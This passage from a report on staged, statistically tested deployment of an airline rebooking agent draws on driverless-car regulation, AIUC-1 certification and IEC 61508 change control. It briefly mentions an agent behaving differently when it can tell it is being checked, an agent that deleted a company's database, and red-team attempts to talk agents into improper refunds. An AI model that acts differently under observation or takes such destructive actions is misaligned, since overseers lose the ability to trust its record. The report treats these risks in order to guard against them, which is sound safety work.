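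They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An airline that followed this advice strictly would probably stop at rung 3, since cancelling a whole flight's bookings is not low-risk. It might have to stop earlier, because some bookings contain medical requests.

### One month at 5%

Five per cent of the airline's traffic is 100 writes a day, or 3,000 in 30 days. If reviewers check every write the agent proposes, including those the guard blocks, and find none dangerous, the 3/*n* rule lets the airline be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's proposed writes are dangerous.

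The month is a good test for common faults. A misunderstanding that affected one write in 200 would appear about 15 times. But if one write in 10,000 were dangerous, the chance of seeing any dangerous writes in the month would be only 26%. At the SIL 1 limit of one in 8.3 million, that chance would be about 0.04%. A month with no dangerous writes therefore does little to distinguish an agent that meets the limit from one that is a thousand times worse.

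A rate just below one in 1,000 would mean almost two dangerous proposals a day in full service. The guard would then have to stop all but about one in 8,330 of them to meet SIL 1. So the guard must meet its target without relying on the agent before the agent can move to rung 4 of the ladder, where it first gets the permissions that could do the most damage.

Software should choose the agent's 5% of requests at random, because employees may keep the awkward ones for themselves. But random selection by passenger would give the agent only about nine of the 180 people on a withdrawn flight, so it would never have to move the whole group. The airline should therefore assign all the passengers on a withdrawn flight together.

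The agent handles very few withdrawn flights during limited operation. If the airline withdraws 40 flights in the month, the agent gets about two. An agent that mishandles half of all withdrawn flights would still have a one-in-four chance of handling both correctly. The criteria for promotion should therefore include a minimum number of withdrawn flights as well as a minimum number of database writes.

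### Looking at the results every day

The 95% figure assumes that the airline fixes the length of the test in advance and looks at the result once. In practice, managers will look every day. If they promote the agent as soon as it has made 3,000 writes in a row without a dangerous one, the test is easier to pass than a fixed-length one, because every failure restarts the count and gives the agent another chance.

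An agent that makes one dangerous proposal in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the original test. Under the new rule, it always passes eventually. This takes about 19,100 writes on average, or a little over six months at 100 a day, and the agent has an 87% chance of promotion within a year. The managers would still see 3,000 clean writes at the end and might report 95% confidence.

Checking the results repeatedly causes the same problem when the airline compares error rates. Suppose it compares the agent's rate of wrong refunds with its staff's, using a test that has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If the airline runs this test ten times, at even intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of finding at least one false difference is about 19%. An airline that stops at the first favourable result will often promote an agent that is no better than its staff.

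A *sequential test* is designed for checking results repeatedly as they accumulate. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version during the Second World War. The airline chooses an unacceptable rate of dangerous proposals and an acceptable one, such as one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. It then keeps a score, which is the probability of the record so far at the acceptable rate divided by its probability at the unacceptable rate.

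The score starts at 1. Each safe write multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each dangerous one multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or one tenth. The airline promotes the agent if the score reaches 20.

If the agent's true rate is the unacceptable one, the score after the next write is on average the same as before, since

0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × (1/10) = 1.

The average score therefore stays at 1 however long the test runs. If more than one unacceptable agent in 20 ever reached a score of 20, stopping each test at that point would push the average above 1, which is impossible. So the chance of wrongly promoting such an agent is at most 5%, even if managers check the score after every write.

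This protection adds only about three days when the record is clean, because the agent needs 3,327 safe writes instead of 3,000. A dangerous proposal adds about 2,560 safe writes, or 26 days, but the earlier record still counts. The airline can also set a lower limit of 1/20, at which it sends the agent back. Two dangerous proposals in the first 1,700 writes would be enough to reach that limit.

After a failure, the airline will usually try to repair the agent, perhaps by rewriting its instructions. The repaired version needs a new score, which gives an unsafe agent another chance to pass. If ten successive repairs left the agent no safer, the chance that at least one version passed could be 40%. To limit this risk, the airline can require a score of 40 for the first version, 80 for the second, 160 for the third and so on. The chances of a wrong promotion are then at most 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625%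 and so on, which never add up to more than 5%. Each doubling requires about 770 more safe writes.

The sequential test still assumes independent writes, so 180 rebookings that follow from one reading of "Friday's night flight" count as a single trial.

### Driverless cars as a precedent

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of regulators approving a learned system in stages. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to offer a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for cars and other light vehicles, and 500,000 for heavy ones. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case with evidence that the vehicles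 pose no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

Like the airline's month at 5%, the mileage requirement mainly exposes common faults. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. A car ten times as dangerous would still have a 90% chance of completing 50,000 miles without such a crash.

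Operating limits reduce the harm from rarer failures. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), a draft of rules for self-driving vehicles, requires manufacturers to declare an *operational design domain*, the roads and conditions for which they designed the vehicle. They must certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside that domain. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or keep its vehicles off the road in certain weather. In an emergency, local officials can order vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct them to leave within two minutes. The airline's operations department should have a similar control that removes the agent's access to a particular flight.

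**Incident reporting** under the new rules covers system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Companies used to report "disengagements", in which the automated system stopped driving or the safety driver took over. Comments to the California DMV supported reporting system failures instead, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025). A count of takeovers depends on the driver as well as the car, since a cautious driver intervenes sooner. A count of rejected proposals on rung 2 is similarly hard to interpret, since a fall could mean that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped reading the proposals.

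### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, was already operating commercially in San Francisco when one of its cars was involved in a serious crash on 2 October 2023. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph, according to the suspension order from California DMV (2023).

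Pulling over normally makes a stopped car safer, but here it increased the risk of further injury. The airline's automatic corrections could fail in a similar way. For example, a program that moves passengers back to their previous flights would make matters worse if those flights had already left. The airline should therefore test its recovery actions in the same situations it uses to test the agent.

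The order also says that Cruise didn't tell officials about the second movement. When Cruise met them the day after the crash, it showed them video that ended at the first stop, and the DMV learned about the second movement from another agency. At the airline, the team that wants to promote the agent shouldn't control the evidence, so the guard's log should go directly to whoever decides on promotion.

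On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The crash had happened under the deployment permit, but the department reasoned that the driverless test cars might behave the same way. It set no end date and required Cruise to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. This is a good model for the airline, whose agent would return to the last stage at which a person can stop the fault and stay there until someone has shown that the correction works.

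San Francisco had wanted stricter conditions for expansion. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says that the city had asked a second regulator, the state's utilities commission, to make the vehicles meet safety requirements before it authorised their expansion.

### Mileage evidence and its comparison group

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The evidence is strong because the distance is more than 5,000 times what California requires for one testing phase.

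These percentages depend on the comparison group. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same cities, excludes motorways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries, which probably makes its advantage there look slightly smaller than it is. The company acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities and that no perfect comparison exists.

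An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. The study examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars drove few miles, their crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

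The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and the other companies didn't volunteer their mileage. The airline should record how many writes of each kind the agent makes on each rung as carefully as it records mistakes, because 12 wrong refunds mean little without the total number of refunds.

The comparison group can also be better than Waymo's, because software can assign each request at random to the agent or to staff. The two groups will then have similar passengers, on the same days and under the same policy. Reviewers can check both groups in the same way without knowing who made each write. The comparison would work well for wrong refunds but would be of little use for dangerous writes, which should be too rare in either group to compare.

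### Whether success carries upward

Results on the lower rungs may overstate the agent's reliability, and even a perfect record on easy cases under close supervision could be weak evidence of how it will handle hard cases without that supervision. On rung 3, the agent handles single bookings with days to spare, whereas on rung 4 it may have to rebook a passenger whose connection leaves in forty minutes. Employees also correct its proposals on rung 2, so the final bookings reflect their work as well as the agent's.

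The airline can meet much of this objection by restricting what the agent may do rather than which cases it receives. On rung 2, the agent can propose a solution for every kind of request, including all 40 flights withdrawn in a month, because an employee has to approve each call. Reviewers should then score the agent's proposals as they were before anyone corrected them. If the agent handled all 40 flights correctly, the airline could be 95% confident that it mishandles no more than about 7% of such flights. Letting it handle two flights on rung 4 would provide far less evidence and put more passengers at risk.

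California's draft rules take a similar approach. Manufacturers must drive their test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", so they can't drive them all on quiet roads. To change the limits of its permit later, a company must submit an updated safety case and, if it operates ordinary cars, drive another 25,000 test miles. The airline could likewise require new evidence whenever it gives the agent a new tool or lets it handle a new kind of request.

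Experience with cars supports both the objection and the reply. Waymo (2026) reports that its safety performance held up when it added airports and expanded to Atlanta, where its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. There are too few Atlanta data to judge serious injuries, since human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over that distance. Cruise had also completed the permit steps, but it became apparent only in commercial service that its cars responded dangerously to a person underneath them.

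As in simulation, the agent may also behave differently if it can tell that someone is checking, a risk the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention. On rung 2, a message such as "awaiting employee approval" would show the agent that a person will catch its mistakes. The airline can keep the agent's instructions and the tools' replies the same on every rung, so that the text the model receives doesn't reveal whether anyone is checking.

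Supervision also keeps the agent from working with the results of its own mistakes, because the booking stays correct when an employee rejects a wrong rebooking. Without this approval step, the agent might find the wrong flight on the booking ten minutes later, assume the passenger chose it and cancel her hotel transfer to match. The airline can test this by planting wrong bookings in the production copy, but it won't see how the agent handles its own uncorrected mistakes until rung 3. It should therefore start that rung with a cap of a few writes an hour and raise it to 20 only after staff have traced the full consequences of some of those mistakes.

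## Agent certificates and what happens when the model changes

An airline that buys its agent from a vendor can't repeat every test the vendor ran, so it will probably ask for a certificate. The vendor can offer one under AIUC-1, a newer scheme for AI agents, but it can't offer an IEC 61508 certificate for the language model, which would probably fall in class III.

### What AIUC-1 covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025, as the security executive Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The July 2026 release has 51 current requirements in six areas. It accompanies AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

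| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from exceeding its authorised privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Test the system before deploying important changes |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Make someone responsible for approving each kind of change |
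| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks |

Most of the safety requirements here concern what an agent writes to people, such as offensive replies or risky advice, so "safety" has a different meaning than it does in a power station. Dangerous database writes fall mainly under reliability, where two of the four requirements concern tool calls.

The first, D003, calls for the vendor to allow only approved tools, check the parameters of each call, limit the rate and value of transactions, and log everything. Human approval of sensitive operations is optional. A check of each call against a written policy before it executes, listed under the security heading, is also optional. This check is the closest match to the airline's guard.

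The second, D004, requires outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. They look for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* describes the report an auditor expects as evidence, which covers the risks tested, the method, the findings and the deadlines for addressing them.

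AIUC gives an example close to the airline's business. To show that an agent can't issue an unauthorised refund, a company provides its tool settings, transaction limits and call records. A tester then attempts the refund, and the report lists the acceptance criteria, any fix and retest, and the remaining risk. The institution that uses the agent decides whether to accept that risk.

A cancellation without a date could get past all this because the agent has permission to cancel bookings, the tool is on the approved list, and the tool accepts a call with no date. To catch it, the tester would have to think of the case, as the airline's analysts did. None of the 51 requirements mentions backups or undoing a write.

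### Who tests, audits and issues

Outside auditors examine the vendor's policies and controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC authorised. BSI, the British standards body, is another, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes it as auditing operational controls. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November.

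An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months if the vendor keeps up the quarterly tests, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. A certificate usually covers particular products, not the whole company. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* reports that the coding tool Cursor holds one. BlackLine also holds one and says it is the first "agentic financial operations platform" to qualify, according to Bramwell (2026) in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*.

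Cursor was also the tool running the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, but an audit of Cursor's product would not normally examine the customer's files or the permissions of a Railway token. AIUC likewise tells the financial regulators that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured and controlled the agent properly.

Zeltser's main objection is that AIUC has a financial stake in the certificates it issues. AIUC writes the requirements, tests the agents and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also accredits the auditors, whereas independent bodies accredit the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

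AIUC also helps vendors close gaps before it tests them, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026). Accredited product certifiers normally may not advise the clients they certify, because they would then be judging their own advice. But some of the criticism also applies to functional safety, where a manufacturer of safety switches chooses and pays its own certifier.

The founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, since it would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This could work for failures that happen often enough. If AIUC insured 100 airlines and each suffered one dangerous write every 11.4 years, it would receive about nine claims a year and would soon notice a weak test. However, the founders also argue on the podcast Security & GRC Decoded that past losses become a poor guide as models change. If so, AIUC could not rely on claims against last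 year's agents to judge whether this year's tests are strict enough.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest in the scheme's adoption and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could itself produce "correlated false confidence". The company has raised $40 million to develop a standard backed by insurance, according to Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*.

### The case for testing every quarter

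The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, praises the scheme for having testable requirements and quarterly tests by outsiders. That is an advantage over a standard whose current edition dates from 2010. AIUC updates its text every quarter, so the tests in April can include a trick that was unknown in January.

Frequent attacks are also a sensible way to look for weaknesses that people will exploit. If a kind of message misleads the agent once in 100 attempts, testers who make 300 attempts have a 95% chance of seeing it. A long record of ordinary service might not reveal the weakness if no passenger has tried such a message.

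The tests provide much less evidence about rare accidents. Cursor's agents went through thousands of evaluations in a dozen categories. If there were 3,000, spread evenly, each category had 250. A clean result in one category would then give an upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate for that kind of test. The attacks are also not a sample of ordinary requests. The airline's agent makes about 182,000 writes in the quarter between outside tests.

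### Other schemes and official standards

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public register called STAR, in which suppliers disclose their security controls. The Alliance has its own catalogues of controls for cloud services and AI, and it also lists ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that suppliers in the register have also been able to display an AIUC-1 certificate since July. The register therefore helps people find AIUC-1 certificates more than it competes with them.

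The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, also announced a joint assurance offering with AIUC in October, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the widely used audit of a service company's controls, as The Professions Cloud explains in *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). An airline could use SOC 2 to check whether the vendor controls access to its servers, but the audit wasn't written for agents that choose their own actions.

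Official standards are less specific. The US standards agency, NIST, has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but the NIST documents that Zeltser discusses are guidance on managing risk and don't lead to a certificate. The EU's AI Act provides for certificates for some high-risk systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates* gives the text of the time limits, which are up to five years for AI covered by EU product law and up to four for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Rebooking passengers is not on that list, so the airline's agent would probably not need a certificate. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if its certificate has not expired. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, which CEN and CENELEC began writing at the European Commission's request.

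### Two certificates for one purchase

Suppose the vendor offers the airline an agent with an AIUC-1 certificate and a guard with an IEC 61508 certificate for use up to SIL 1.

| | AIUC-1, for the agent | IEC 61508, for the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Object certified | A named agent product, within a scope the vendor proposes | A specified version of the guard, for stated safety functions |
| Hazard analysis | A list of risk categories with severity levels | An analysis that traces each hazardous event to a safety function |
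| Failure target | None | Fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour |
| Independence | An outside auditor, with AIUC as tester and issuer | An independent person is enough at SIL 1, but SIL 4 needs an independent organisation |
| Change | The vendor approves and tests listed changes, and outsiders retest every quarter | Engineers analyse the effects of every change before making it |

The airline could learn from the AIUC-1 report whether testers had recently talked the agent into an improper refund, and what the vendor did about it. It should check that the report covers the tools and model version it is buying, and ask for the latest quarterly results. It would not learn how often the agent makes a dangerous write, or what the airline's own cancellation tool does when the date is missing.

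The guard's certificate would come with a safety manual, which IEC 61508 requires for reusable components. The manual would state which calls the guard blocks and what the airline must do for the certificate to apply, such as preventing the agent from editing the list of withdrawn flights. At Buncefield, the equivalent instruction was to fit the padlock. Both certificates are useful to the airline because the guard could meet its target every year while the agent sent refunds to the wrong Maria Santos. Even with both, the airline must still analyze the hazards of its own database.

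### A new model version

Six months later, the supplier announces that it will withdraw the model and offers a newer version. Under IEC 61508, the change begins with a written request describing the change, the reason for it and the hazards it could affect. Nobody installs the new version until an authorized person has approved the request.

Engineers then do an *impact analysis* to work out what else the change could affect. In ordinary software, they follow the connections between requirements, code and tests. If a programmer changes how the refund tool rounds amounts, the connections lead to the payment instructions and the daily limit, but not to the cancellation tool. According to IEC's summary, the third edition has a new table of management activities that includes tracking these connections.

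Retraining the model can alter any of its answers, so engineers have to assume that everything the agent does may have changed. They can still analyse the permissions, the guard and the backups around the model. These are the same as before, but the new model may interact with them differently. For example, if it sends several calls at once where the old model waited for each result, two calls may reach the same booking within milliseconds of each other.

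How far back the engineers must go after a model change depends on the original safety case. If the guard meets its target however the agent behaves, the target stays the same. If the airline assumed that only one write in 10,000 would be dangerous, it no longer has evidence for that figure and must return to the safety requirements.

Engineers then run *regression tests*, repeating tests that the old version passed to see whether the change has broken anything. The 2010 edition recommends regression testing for modified software, and the third edition adds requirements on it, according to IEC's summary.

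A regression test of the guard is simple, because the same call should give the same result every time. With an agent, engineers have to compare failure rates. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 1,000 runs and the new one fails 15 of 1,000. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Engineers would need about 7,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 1% to 1.5%.

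Engineers should also add tests, because a new version can have new weaknesses. In the Princeton tests, GPT-5.5 handled the rewording that had troubled GPT-5.2, but lost accuracy when the format of the data changed. Engineers who retested only the rewording would have missed this weakness. A better success rate is not enough to approve an update either, since the two models committed about the same number of violations.

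AIUC-1 covers the same update more briefly. It lists the choice of model among the changes that need an accountable person's approval, and the vendor must test such changes before deployment. For changes not on the list, it gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of when to seek approval. That threshold would catch a large change in performance, but it could miss a rise in dangerous writes from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, which would add about one failure to a test of 1,000 requests.

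Finally, the engineers *revalidate* the installed system. At the airline, the new version would go through the production copy and then the ladder of limited operation again. At 100 writes a day, it would need 30 days of approved proposals on rung 2 and about 33 days each on rungs 3 and 4, or a little over three months in all. If the supplier replaces its models twice a year, each version would spend about half of its six months in limited operation. The airline's contract should therefore keep the old version available at least until the new one completes rung 4, so that the old version can handle the rest of the traffic.

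### Changed instructions, new tools and silent updates

Even a harmless-looking edit to the agent's instructions can change its behavior. If someone at the airline adds "Resolve requests without unnecessary questions," the agent may guess a date that it used to ask for. The engineers can't limit the impact analysis to conversations about dates, because the instructions are input to the whole model. AIUC-1 requires approval for "material" changes to instructions, so someone has to decide in advance whether an edit is material. It would be safer to treat every edit as a new version and run the full set of regression tests, because the few thousand dollars of computing is less than a wrong guess would cost.

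The airline then adds a tool that merges duplicate customer records. The engineers have to revisit the hazard analysis, because the tool can do harm that no earlier tool could. It might combine the bookings of two customers called Maria Santos, and separating them could take days. The guard needs a new rule, perhaps that both records must have the same date of birth and passport number. The engineers also have to rerun the old guard tests, which takes only seconds, in case the new rule interferes with an existing one.

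The hardest change to manage is one that the airline doesn't know about. A provider might replace a model without changing its name, or adjust a filter on its servers. Nobody then writes a modification request, so the process never starts. AIUC recommends that companies keep records of their providers' duties to notify them of changes. The airline should also insist on a fixed model version in its contract and check that the provider complies.

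One way to detect a model change is to send the agent the same test requests every night. Suppose the agent normally leaves the date out of three calls in 1,000, and an unannounced update raises this to 30. With 300 test requests a night, the airline would expect about one omission before the update and nine after it. An alarm that goes off at five omissions would catch the change on the first night about 95% of the time and give a false alarm about once in 14 months. When the alarm goes off, software can return the agent to rung 2 until someone finds the reason. This method only detects changes that affect the test requests, so the guard has to handle errors caused by other changes.

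### Proven in use

IEC 61508 allows engineers to rely on a component that is *proven in use*. They must show from its service record that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the safety function it belongs to. The record must cover a specific configuration with a restricted, clearly specified function, used in conditions close enough to those of the new use. The component's owners must also have had a reliable way to notice failures.

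A language model that can discuss almost anything hardly meets the condition about a restricted function, even before anyone replaces it. Replacing the model also makes most of its operating record inapplicable. If the old version made 365,000 writes in six months and checks found none dangerous, the airline could put its rate of dangerous writes below about one in 120,000. After a day of full service, the new version would have made 2,000 writes, and if none were dangerous, the airline could only put its rate below one in 670. The old record covers a different model's answers, though it may still help the airline describe its passengers' requests.

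The guard's track record still applies when the model changes, because the guard's code stays the same. After two years and four models, the guard may have checked 1.46 million writes. Engineers can use this as evidence that it runs without crashing, reads the right list and applies its rules under load.

The guard's rules may no longer be sufficient after a model update, because the new model changes the conditions in which the guard is used. Suppose an employee mistakenly asks the agent to cancel all the bookings on a flight that is still due to operate. The old model tried to do this in one call, and the guard blocked it. The new model cancels the bookings one at a time, and the guard allows every call because each affects a single booking, even though it has blocked every bulk cancellation so far. After each update, engineers should therefore compare the calls that the old and new models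 propose, and treat any new pattern as a possible gap in the rules.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Repeating the whole assessment for every version is expensive, so a company may want to reuse some earlier evidence. AIUC prefers to reassess only what a change affects, if the company can show how far the effects extend. The airline can do this for the guard and the backups, but not for individual parts of the model.

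An assessor could instead argue that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If she is 95% sure that the old version made dangerous proposals less than once in 1,000 writes, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, she can be at least 85% sure that the new one also meets that limit. This is because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 5% plus 10%, the same calculation as for the three layers of protection. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine such beliefs with new test results.

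The 90% is hard to justify. Suppliers usually intend an update to be an improvement, but they don't usually measure how often it leads an airline's agent to make dangerous writes. If the airline had followed 30 updates and none had made the agent more dangerous, the 3/*n* rule would support the figure with 95% confidence, but following that many would take 15 years at two updates a year. This also assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones.

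Companies would gather new evidence faster if they worked together. AIUC suggests that industry and regulators develop shared assurance arrangements and consistent notices of changes. A supplier could give many airlines early access to a new version, and each could run it with its own tools on a copy of its production system. If 50 airlines each ran 2,000 realistic cases, they would have 100,000 results before any of them let the new version change a real booking.
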